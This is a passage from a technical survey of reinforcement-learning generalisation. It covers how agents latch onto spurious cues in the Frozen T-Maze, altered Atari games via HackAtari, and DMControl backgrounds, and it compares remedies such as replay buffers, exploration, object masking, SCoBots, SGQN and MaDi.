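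In Diversion, the agent observes everything it needs, with seven bits for its column and one for its row. During training, the best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row bit. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row. PPO agents failed to transfer in both environments, as they had in the maze.

These results matter for methods that try to identify relevant features, though this is an inference because Suau and colleagues tested no such method. Which features look relevant depends on the trajectories used to train the method. In Diversion, the row bit has the same value throughout the agent's usual route, so nothing in those episodes could connect it with reward. In the T-Maze, location could perfectly predict the reward after the first step of habitual behaviour, so a detector trained on that behaviour could classify the start signal as irrelevant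 from then on. If the method then masked the signal from memory or gave the agent a bonus for following location, it would strengthen the habit. Data from more varied behaviour would give the detector a chance to find the missing variable.

### Widening the data

The remedies Suau and colleagues tested all make the training data more varied. PPO learns only from its latest batch of experience, whereas deep Q-network (DQN) training stores past experience in a replay buffer, so it also learns from the different routes the agent took earlier. The researchers varied the buffer's size and the amount of randomness in the agent's actions.

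| Training method | Frozen T-Maze | Diversion | Key2Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fails to transfer | Fails to transfer | Fails to transfer |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 steps | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 steps | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| DQN, small buffer, 10% random actions | Transfers | Improves | No improvement |
| PPO, 20% random actions | Transfers | Improves | No improvement |

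A small buffer fails because newer experience pushes out older experience, until only the latest, very similar policies are left in it.

A follow-up helps to explain why randomness did not work in Key2Door. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how often an agent would have the key when it reached the door in a slightly different version of the corridor. An agent that moved entirely at random had it 83.2 per cent of the time. An agent that took 20 per cent of its actions at random, and so chose the better of its two actions 90 per cent of the time, had it 99.9 per cent of the time. With that much randomness, an agent would therefore almost never reach the door without the key, which is the situation it needs to learn about.

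These are toy environments, built to show the problem clearly, and the paper doesn't measure how common the problem is in realistic ones. But it cites earlier reports that fit its explanation. Some game-playing agents used background clouds or the game timer as cues, and some agents that controlled simulated bodies failed when they started from unfamiliar postures.

### Giving rare cases more weight

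Suau also tried changing how the agent learns from the data it has. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected return after action *a* in state *s*, and $V^{\pi}$ the critic's estimate of the average return. The difference between them is the advantage. If the critic works from a representation Φ that ignores some variables, the advantage becomes

$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s,a)=\big(1-P^{\pi}(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\tilde Q\big)$$

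where $\tilde Q$ is the average value of all the other state-action pairs that Φ treats as the same state. The first factor is small for pairs that occur often and close to 1 for rare ones. Training on advantages therefore gives habitual behaviour less weight.

The effect is large in Key2Door. Suppose the critic sees only that the agent is at the door, and the agent moves right to open it. The Q-value is 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy, but the advantages change as the agent improves:

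| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both training and the test, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the test. In the T-Maze, the advantage-trained agents used the signal throughout and took various paths.

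PPO normally uses advantages, so its failure in the first paper is puzzling. Suau suggests that a common implementation step causes this failure by normalising the advantages in each batch, which removes the extra weight on rare cases. Restoring that step in Key2Door made the agents fail the test again. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments, where the agent may never encounter the rare case and so would have no data on it to weight.

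### Exploring beyond the usual route

Exploration can also help in a simpler way, by teaching the agent what to do in places it would otherwise not visit. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent started in one corner during training and another during testing, while the goal stayed in the same place. It stored a separate value for each action in each cell and used no neural network, so it could not have learned to ignore a variable.

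One type of agent explored by taking a random action with a fixed probability. The other favoured actions it had rarely tried:

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\left[Q(s,a')+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a')}}\right]$$

Here *t* is the number of steps so far, *N* is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that cell, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. Both types soon found the best route in training. Over 100 runs, the second type also reliably found the best route from the new corner, while the first did worse and its results varied widely.

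Jiang and colleagues then built a neural-network version, EDE, which explores where the agent is uncertain because it lacks experience. On Procgen's unseen levels, its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, an earlier method in the same family. Exploration also helps an agent learn the training levels, which may explain part of the gain. In the survival game Crafter, EDE scored 11.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the same agent with its original exploration method. But Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so this did not test transfer from a limited set of training environments.

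It is harder to say whether exploration can help in places the agent could never have visited. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) calls a new context reachable if the agent could have got to its starting state during training. The new corner of the grid is reachable, but a maze with a new background colour is not, because no action changes the background.

The example is a cross-shaped maze with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm. On the shortest routes, colour perfectly predicts the right action, but it no longer does once the agent visits the other arms. The Explore-Go method starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, then trains the agent only on the steps that follow. Standard PPO agents solved the training mazes but often failed with a new colour.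 Agents trained with Explore-Go did significantly better over 100 runs.

The method was much less successful on Procgen. It made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games, and appeared to help in three and hurt in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy did not find starting states that were varied enough.

More exploration is not always better, either. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents in 200 contexts of Four Rooms, a grid of rooms joined by doorways, and tested them in 200 unreachable ones. Agents that explored throughout training tried a larger share of the possible actions than Explore-Go agents did, but they transferred less well and their value estimates were less accurate. An exploring agent often visits a state without learning how well it could do from there, and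 training on the resulting wrong estimates can introduce new misleading correlations. Explore-Go avoids much of this by letting the agent try to solve the task from each new starting state. Unlike methods that restart episodes from critical states, it doesn't choose those states for their importance. The experiment does not fully separate the effects of accurate values and wider coverage.

Varied states may help language-model agents too. *State2State* (2026) adds a training stage based on target states collected by an explorer. Random exploration worked better than exploration by a strong language model, apparently because it went deeper and found more varied states. After training on ALFWorld's household tasks, agents that had first gone through this stage in ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, did better than agents that had not.

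An agent can benefit from varied states even after its original training ends. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) copied trained policies into new networks, a process called distillation. In Four Rooms, the original agent had a return of 0.92 in training and 0.74 in the test. The researchers trained ten copies on its behaviour after exploratory starts and averaged their outputs. Together, the copies did significantly better in the test. Collecting the extra data took about 12 per cent more environment steps.

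With a simulated robot arm, a copy trained only on the original policy's usual runs had a test return of 0.39. A second copy, also trained on runs from random starting poses in the same four training contexts, had a test return of 0.49. Its return in training was 1.14, so most of the gap between training and test returns remained.

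## Atari games with simplified rules, and the effect of masking all but the objects

Agents trained on Atari 2600 games have weaknesses similar to the one researchers built the Frozen T-Maze to expose. These games have long been the most common test of reinforcement learning, and the best agents outscore people in all of them. But most experiments train and test an agent on the same version of a game, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent depends on a misleading cue. Researchers can check this with HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. They have also used it to test a simple way of picking out relevant features by hiding everything on the screen except the objects.

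### Changing a game through its memory

Agents play Atari games through software called the Arcade Learning Environment. The games' source code is proprietary, so researchers can't rewrite the rules. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) instead overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move, and setting those to the same number makes the cars travel side by side.

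Pong needed more work. The game stores the height of the computer opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. It rewrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. To create a "lazy" opponent, HackAtari compares the ball's current and previous positions to find which way it is moving. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, the opponent's paddle stays where it hit the ball. It moves normally again once the agent returns the ball.

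The collection has grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. *JAXtari* (2026) reimplements Atari-style games in code that researchers can change, which avoids memory editing.

### Why easier games make a fairer test

When an agent scores lower in an altered game, the game may simply be harder. To make that explanation unlikely, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly chose changes that should leave people's scores the same or raise them. In one altered version of Freeway, the cars stand still. In Frostbite, the player normally jumps between drifting ice floes, but in one altered version the floes are lined up and motionless.

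A game that is easier for people could still be hard for an agent to learn, so Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the altered versions. In Pong, an agent trained on the ordinary game scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while an agent trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent's score fell from 2,312 to 456 in a new maze, while an agent trained in that maze scored 2,228. Since agents could learn both altered games, the drops were failures of transfer.

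Kangaroo is a less convincing case. The player is a mother kangaroo climbing to her joey while monkeys attack her, and the "no danger" version removes the monkeys and their coconuts. The PPO agent's score fell from 1,838 to zero, but an agent trained on the safe version also scored zero. Agents did learn to reach the joey when they started on random floors, some closer to it, so the difficulty was probably finding the first reward. In the ordinary game, fighting monkeys brings 4.5 times as many points as following the goal in the manual. An agent that learned to fight was pursuing what the game rewarded, and the altered version removed that reward, so its failure there is weak evidence that it had relied on a misleading cue.

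### How agents and people coped

In the 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues trained each agent from scratch on a single game, then tested the agents on 32 variations of 17 games with no further training. The pixel-based agents were PPO, DQN, three relatives of DQN (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience on many machines at once and uses a larger network. Other agents received information about the objects on the screen instead of the full image.

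The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers analysed 128, having excluded those who were inactive or had technical trouble. The paper gives the second number as 134 in one place, but as 128 in its description of the set-up and in its appendix.

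To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtracted the score of a random player, *R*, from each score *M*:

$$\text{Change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21, and a random player scores about −20.6 in both the original and simplified versions. With the simplified rules, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, reducing its margin over the random player by about 85 per cent. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, reducing its margin by 10 per cent. People's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, increasing their margin by 55 per cent.

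| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Frostbite, motionless floes | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15, and the other pixel-based agents generally lost more. IMPALA's average across all the variations was still above the expert human level, because it started with very high scores in some games and kept them.

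The human results are good evidence that most of the altered games are no harder, but weaker evidence of how well people transfer what they have learned. The participants were beginners, so a gain of three points in Pong counted as a large improvement, and IMPALA still beat them easily in the altered game. They always played the altered version last, after they had practiced the most. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, so their test was few-shot, while the agents' was zero-shot. A sample instruction page also describes the change in advance ("All cars are stopped"), although the researchers later asked participants to identify it. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gain in Frostbite, but these differences make the gap between people and agents hard to measure.

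### The Pong shortcut

The lazy opponent exposes a shortcut that went unnoticed for years in Pong, one of the simplest Atari games. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents place their paddle by watching the opponent's paddle. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball's height, so the paddle's height is a good estimate of the ball's, and an agent that copies it will usually be in the right place to return the ball.

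The opponent's position is a spurious feature. It correlates with the right action because of how the opponent is programmed, whereas in the Frozen T-Maze the correlation came from the agent's own habits. The lazy opponent breaks this correlation at the worst time for the agent, because the opponent's paddle freezes just as the ball comes towards the agent. An agent that had learned to follow the ball would find the game easier, since the opponent would start each defence late.

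Delfosse and colleagues classify this failure, like CoinRun's, as goal misgeneralisation. This fits if the agent's goal is to match the opponent's height, which it still does well. But one could also call it a capability failure, since the agent can no longer return the ball and there is no separate evidence that matching the opponent is its goal.

Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice of action, do not reveal the shortcut. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent played properly. They show where the relevant information is but not how the agent uses it. The agent might use the ball to aim and the opponent to choose a shot, or it might estimate the ball's height from the opponent, and the map could look the same. This may also limit methods that train a network to attend to highlighted regions,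 because an agent can attend to the ball and still base its actions on something else. Changing the game and watching what the agent does is a more direct test. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches, comparing where agents attend in Breakout with how they cope when the bricks change colour.

### Making the agent's reasons readable

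Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut with agents they call SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), whose decisions a person can inspect. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions compute relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the agent's paddle to the ball.
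3. A decision tree chooses an action from these properties and relations. The researchers first train a small neural network with PPO and then convert it into the tree.

If the tree bases its moves on the distance to the opponent, a person can read that in its branches and remove the distance from the list. The agent then has to learn from what remains, including the distance to the ball. A person can also add a reward based on the relations:

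$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, g_k$$

Here each $g_k$ is the value of a relation, and the weight $\alpha_k$ makes it a reward or a penalty. A negative weight on the distance between the agent's paddle and the ball rewards the agent for staying close to the ball. A person chooses what triggers this intrinsic reward.

With this guidance, SCoBots no longer failed when the opponent was hidden or lazy. They also matched or beat ordinary pixel-based agents in the nine original games tested. But as with the recoloured key and door, someone had to recognise the misleading cue first. The readable tree makes that easier, but it could be large in a game with many objects.

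In the 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues report that SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, with losses of less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. In Freeway with stopped cars, SCoBots' score rose from 30 to 41, while an agent that fed a list of objects into an ordinary neural network fell from 31 to zero. The two agents also differ in their inputs, so this doesn't show that the decision tree was responsible. In some games, SCoBots started from a lower score. In Breakout they scored 21 before and after a colour change, compared with 391 for pixel-based PPO in the original game.

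### Hiding everything except the objects

Choosing properties and relations for every game takes expert work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler method called OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking). It finds a box around each object and blacks out every pixel outside the boxes. The agent then learns from the masked images using PPO and a standard image-processing network.

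The masking has four versions. Object masks keep each object's appearance. Binary masks fill the box around each object with white, so only positions and sizes remain. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, and "planes" put each type in a separate image. The researchers compared these with raw pixels and with a symbolic list of the objects' properties. For each kind of input, they trained three agents on 40 million frames of each original game, then tested them on HackAtari variations without further training.

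Every agent scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. The last column gives results from a second set of tests, in which the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random.

| What the agent received | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent | Lazy opponent, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 21.00 | −4.38 | not reported | −7.06 |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 | 12.06 |
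| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 | 11.56 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 | 2.62 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 | 16.88 |
| Symbolic list | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 | −19.25 |

Masking clearly helped against the lazy opponent, but it isn't obvious why. The opponent's paddle is an object, so all four kinds of mask leave this misleading cue visible, and Pong has little background to hide. The symbolic list also contained only objects, yet the agent that used it lost every point. Picking out the objects was therefore not enough, and the form in which the agent received them made a large difference.

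Blüml and colleagues suggest that the image-processing network provides the missing part. Such networks first combine information from neighbouring pixels. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when it bounces off it, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. A list doesn't encode nearness in this way, so the ball's height and the opponent's height are just two numbers that predict the right move about equally well. This explanation is plausible, but the raw-pixel agent had the same kind of network and still failed, so masking must contribute something that the explanation doesn't make clear.

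The results also vary considerably between agents. The 95 per cent interval for binary masks runs from −2 to 20. Using unmasked pixels, C51 scored 18.00 against the lazy opponent, but its score fell to 1.25 with random repeats.

Training time may matter too. The raw-pixel agents in the OCCAM experiments had 40 million frames of training, and those in the 2025 HackAtari study had 200 million. Both studies tested them against the lazy opponent with random repeats:

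| Raw-pixel agent | After 40 million frames | After 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | −3.94 | −15 |
| C51 | 1.25 | −13 |
| MDQN | −6.94 | −16 |
| PPO | −7.06 | −15 |

All four did worse after longer training. This resembles the Frozen T-Maze, where agents began to ignore the signal as they settled into a route. But neither study set out to compare training times, and the agents may differ in other ways. The pattern also affects how to read the 2025 study's comparison of masks with pixels, because its masked agents trained for only 40 million frames.

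### New colours and new rules

Masks gave more consistent protection against new colours than against new rules.

| Game and change | Raw pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours for both fighters | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| Riverraid, new colour set | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
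| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 |

Binary masks predictably cope with new colours, since they contain none. Object masks keep the colours, and they lost more performance in Boxing and Breakout. The results also depend on the object finder still working. The masks came from OCAtari, a tool made for these games, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if new colours made a detector miss an object.

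In Freeway, both kinds of masked agent scored zero when the cars stood still, although crossing the road had become trivial. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents depended on the cars' usual movement. The masks kept the cars, which are relevant objects, but what the agents had learned about them no longer applied.

### The missing river in Riverraid

In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river, shoots enemies and loses a jet by hitting the bank. All four masks remove the banks because they are not among the detected objects. In training, the masked agents scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly more than the raw-pixel agent's 7,849. When HackAtari made the river straight and gave it a constant width, the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932, while the raw-pixel agent still scored 6,689.

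The straight river is no harder for an agent that can see it. DQN, which uses raw pixels, improved from 8,987 to 13,066, and the raw-pixel PPO agent also improved slightly in the tests with random repeats.

Blüml and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which is that an agent can learn the river's layout by playing, without seeing it, but then performs worse if the layout changes. The details have to be inferred. The masked agents may have learned where the banks are from the objects that usually appear near them, or from how far the jet has flown. In the straight river, they would then keep steering around where the banks used to be. HackAtari also leaves enemies and fuel in their usual places, where some may now be out of reach beyond the bank. An agent that sees the bank can ignore them, but a masked agent might fly into the bank trying to reach them. Neither explanation has been tested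 directly. A simple test could be to add the banks to the masks and train the agents again.

If this account is right, the masks removed a relevant feature and the agents relied on a spurious one instead. Similarly, an agent in the door maze that couldn't make out the door relied on colour. In Riverraid, the training score didn't reveal the problem, because agents could score as well by memorising the river as by seeing it. Keeping only the objects is therefore an imperfect way to keep what is relevant, since it leaves in the opponent's paddle in Pong, which is misleading, and removes the riverbank in Riverraid, which can destroy the jet.

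### Describing objects by their relation to the player

The failure of the symbolic list in Pong suggests looking at how an agent receives information about objects, as well as which objects it receives. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such lists usually give each object's position on the screen, although the right action tends to depend on where the object is relative to the player. They choose one object as an anchor, usually the player, and subtract its position and velocity from those of every object:

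$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}} \qquad\qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_{\text{anchor}}$$

In the game Asterix, the player collects objects such as cauldrons on several platforms. Suppose the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), with the platform given first. The difference between their positions is (0, 5), the same as when the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9). An agent that receives screen positions has to learn to move right separately in each case, while one that receives differences has to learn it only once. Relative positions are therefore a simple kind of abstract state.

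Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari variations. The same transformer network lost 30 per cent of its score when given screen positions and 4 per cent when given relative positions. They measured these losses from the lowest possible score, not from a random player's score, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the 2025 study. Relative positions also improved play in the original games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score, the transformer's score rose from 0.54 to 1.10 and a simpler network's from 0.62 to 0.77. A pixel-based PPO agent scored 0.69.

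The method guarantees the same response only when the whole scene shifts together. It doesn't select which objects the agent should use, so in Pong the opponent's paddle remains in the list. Subtracting the anchor's position also removes the anchor's location on the screen, and an agent that needs it must infer it from fixed objects. Someone also has to choose the anchor, and experiments with a game of tag showed that the gains depend on choosing an object that matters to the agent's decisions. For a table-football game in which the agent controls eleven figures, the researchers chose the ball.

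## Simulated robots against new backgrounds: teaching the network where to look

In the Atari experiments, a separate tool found the objects and blacked out the rest of the screen. A network can also learn which pixels to use. Researchers have mostly tested this on simulated robots, which learn a task from camera images with a plain background and then repeat it with new colours or a video playing behind them. In both settings, the task depends on the robot's body and not on the scenery, so these tests suit methods that pick out relevant pixels.

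### The benchmark

Most of the experiments use the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which changes how a set of physics simulations look without changing how they work. The tasks include making a two-legged walker stand or walk, swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, catching a ball in a cup, and spinning a hinged object with a mechanical finger. At each step the agent sees three successive images of 84 by 84 pixels. Scores run from 0 to 1,000. The agent usually trains for 500,000 steps with one fixed background, then takes the tests with no further training.

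In the "colour hard" test, the colours of the robot, floor and background vary at random. "Video easy" puts a video behind the robot but keeps the floor. "Video hard" also removes the floor and the robot's shadow.

The methods below all build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions. SAC on its own transfers badly. In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) trained SAC agents on the cart-and-pole task, where they averaged 850 in training, 398 on video easy and 158 on video hard.

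### When the scenery predicts reward

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) use the term "observational overfitting" for an agent's reliance on spurious features of the images it sees. Their example is an agent that learned 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and was rewarded for moving right. A saliency map, or importance map, highlighted the timer, the clouds and background textures. The background scrolls backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so it is a good indicator of progress.

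Saliency maps can expose a misleading cue. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added "hint pixels", which encoded an expert's most likely action, to Atari images and trained networks to imitate the expert. In all three games, these networks' maps differed clearly from those of networks given random hints. But, as in Pong, a map doesn't show how an agent uses what it looks at. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) altered the displayed score in several ways. The agent's play worsened by different amounts, while the maps stayed similar.

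Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, followed an agent's attention as it drove. They trained a PPO agent to keep to the right-hand lane on a simple route in Duckietown, a driving simulator. They then froze the agent and trained a second network to produce a mask *m*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, by minimising

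$$L_{\text{mask}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(s\odot m)-\pi(s)\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here *s* is the image, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The first term keeps the agent's actions on the masked image close to its actions on the full one. The second term, weighted by α, penalises the mask for every pixel it lets through. Together they leave roughly the smallest part of the image that produces the same driving.

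The mask normally kept the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the centre. On two new maps, the agent had to turn left at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake, which it had never done in training. Its attention gradually drifted from the white line to the grass and water, and the agent got stuck.

Both maps had a new route as well as new scenery, so either could have caused the failure. The agent also did much worse on a map called zigzag, which has difficult bends but the same kind of grassy surroundings as the training map. An unfamiliar route may therefore be enough to hurt the agent's performance.

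The same agent earned a higher return with the masked image than with the full image on nine of the ten maps. The exception was one of the two maps where its attention had drifted. Shi and colleagues also compared masks of different quality, using hand-drawn outlines of the lane lines. The share of background that a mask removed explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in return. Multiplied by the share of the lane lines that the mask kept, it explained between 50 and 76 per cent, depending on the map, so removing the background is of little use if the mask also hides the lines.

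### Disguising the training images

The main alternative to finding relevant pixels is data augmentation, which alters training images in ways that should not affect the right action. Light versions crop the image or shift it by a few pixels. A stronger version, random overlay, blends each image *o* with a photograph *x* from a large collection of scenes:

$$\tau(o)=0.5\,o+0.5\,x$$

Another, random convolution, passes the image through a random filter that changes colours and textures but largely preserves shapes.

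The usual comparisons are SODA and SVEA, two methods that rely on augmentation and don't explicitly identify which pixels matter. SODA trains the encoder to represent an altered image similarly to the original. SVEA trains the critic on both versions but computes the target values only from the original.

In Bertoin and colleagues' tests on five tasks, SODA and SVEA both averaged 836 on video easy, but only 430 and 468 on video hard. DrQ and RAD, which only shift or crop the image, averaged 129 and 119 on video hard, about the same as plain SAC. The type of augmentation clearly matters. Overlaid photographs look somewhat like a video background, so anyone who chooses them has already anticipated what the test will change.

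### Training on the network's own saliency map

Bertoin and colleagues' method, the saliency-guided Q-network (SGQN), adds two losses to SAC. One makes the critic depend on a small set of pixels, and the other trains the encoder to recognise those pixels when the image changes.

Both losses start from a saliency map of the critic. For an image *s* and action *a*, the critic estimates the expected return *Q*(*s*, *a*). Backpropagation, the procedure that normally calculates how to adjust a network's weights, can also calculate how much *Q* would change if each pixel changed slightly:

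$$M(Q,s,a)=\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}$$

SGQN uses a variant called guided backpropagation, which masks out negative gradients. It then sets the highest 5 per cent of the values (2 per cent in tasks where the moving parts are small) to 1 and the rest to 0. At 5 per cent, the resulting mask $M_\rho$ keeps the equivalent of about 350 of the 7,056 pixels in an image.

The consistency loss compares the critic's estimates for the full and masked images:

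$$L_C=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M_\rho,a)\big)^2\right]$$

If the critic assigns a value of 50 to the full image and 42 to the masked one, the loss for that image is (50 − 42)² = 64. Training reduces this loss by making the critic rely less on the hidden pixels. The critic's usual loss still applies, so it must also keep predicting returns accurately.

For the second loss, a small decoder has to predict the original image's mask from the encoder's representation of an augmented copy:

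$$L_{SL}=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{BCE}\big(\hat{M}(\tau(s),a),\,M_\rho(Q,s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the predicted mask, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. To keep this loss low, the encoder has to, for example, find the walker's legs behind a superimposed photograph.

This procedure is somewhat circular, since the map shows what the critic currently uses, which may not be what the task requires. At first the critic's weights are random, so the map is too. Bertoin and colleagues argue that even a random scatter of pixels preserves enough information, because neighbouring pixels are similar, and that the map improves along with the value estimates. This explains how training can get started but doesn't guarantee that the mask ends up keeping the right pixels. If a misleading cue predicted the return perfectly in training, as the end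 wall did in CoinRun, the mask could keep it.

In the robot tests, though, SGQN did much better than augmentation alone. Bertoin and colleagues also tested each loss separately:

| Agent | Training | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 748 |

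The consistency loss uses no augmentation, so the second row shows the effect of focusing on salient pixels alone. Part of the gain comes from better learning in general, since the training score also rose. The cart-and-pole task is a cleaner comparison because the consistency loss barely changed the training score there (850 to 863). It still raised the score from 398 to 663 on video easy and from 158 to 228 on video hard.

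On video hard, mask prediction helped about as much as the consistency loss, and the two together helped far more than either alone. Having two extra losses doesn't by itself explain this result, because when Bertoin and colleagues combined SODA with SVEA, the combination averaged 401 on video hard, less than SVEA alone.

SGQN was also tested on a simulated robot arm, with new colours and textures for the table and background. In a reaching task, it scored 31.8 in training and averaged 24.9 in three test scenes, while SVEA fell from 32.2 to −6.1. In a harder task, inserting a peg into a box, SGQN scored 184 in training and 155 in one test scene but −72 in another, where SODA scored 17. Focusing on salient pixels did not reliably protect the agent even against a change of colour.

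### Learning a mask from the reward

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, define relevance by the best possible policy instead of the agent's current one. A pixel is a distraction in a given state if no change to its value would alter the optimal policy or the optimal value function *Q*\*. For such a pixel $p_i$,

$$\frac{\partial Q^*(s,a)}{\partial p_i}=0$$

SGQN takes the same derivative of the critic's current estimate, which can differ from *Q*\*. The definition also has a problem because it considers pixels one at a time. Changing one pixel of a large red target leaves the target easy to see, so each of its pixels could count as a distraction, even though hiding all of them would make the task impossible.

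MaDi doesn't need to calculate this derivative. It places a small network, the Masker, in front of the encoder. The Masker gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the image dimmed accordingly. The Masker is trained only on the critic's loss. If it dims pixels that are useful to the critic, the critic's error rises. With random overlay, the background of a stored image changes each time the image is used in training, but the value the critic should predict stays the same. Dimming the background therefore makes that value easier to predict.

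The Masker adds only 0.2 per cent to the number of parameters, compared with about 25 per cent for SGQN's extra parts. Unlike SGQN, it doesn't need a preset share of pixels to keep. Bertoin and colleagues chose that share by looking at example masks. On the cart-and-pole task, keeping 5 per cent of pixels instead of 2 lowered SGQN's score on video hard from 569 to 457.

Because MaDi is SVEA with a Masker added, Grooten and colleagues could test the mask and the augmentation separately. These are averages over six tasks on video hard:

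| | No augmentation | Random overlay |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Learned mask | 183 | 664 |

The mask barely helped without augmentation, because the background never changed in training and hiding it did little to improve the critic. With augmentation, the mask added 183 points, though it didn't help in every task. The score rose from 327 to 758 in ball-in-cup but fell slightly in walker-walk, from 526 to 504.

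SGQN's consistency loss did help without augmentation. A likely reason is that SGQN always limits the mask to a small share of the pixels, whatever the training images contain. This assumes that the relevant part of the image is small, which is true in these tasks. MaDi makes no such assumption and has to learn from the augmented images that the background is unreliable.

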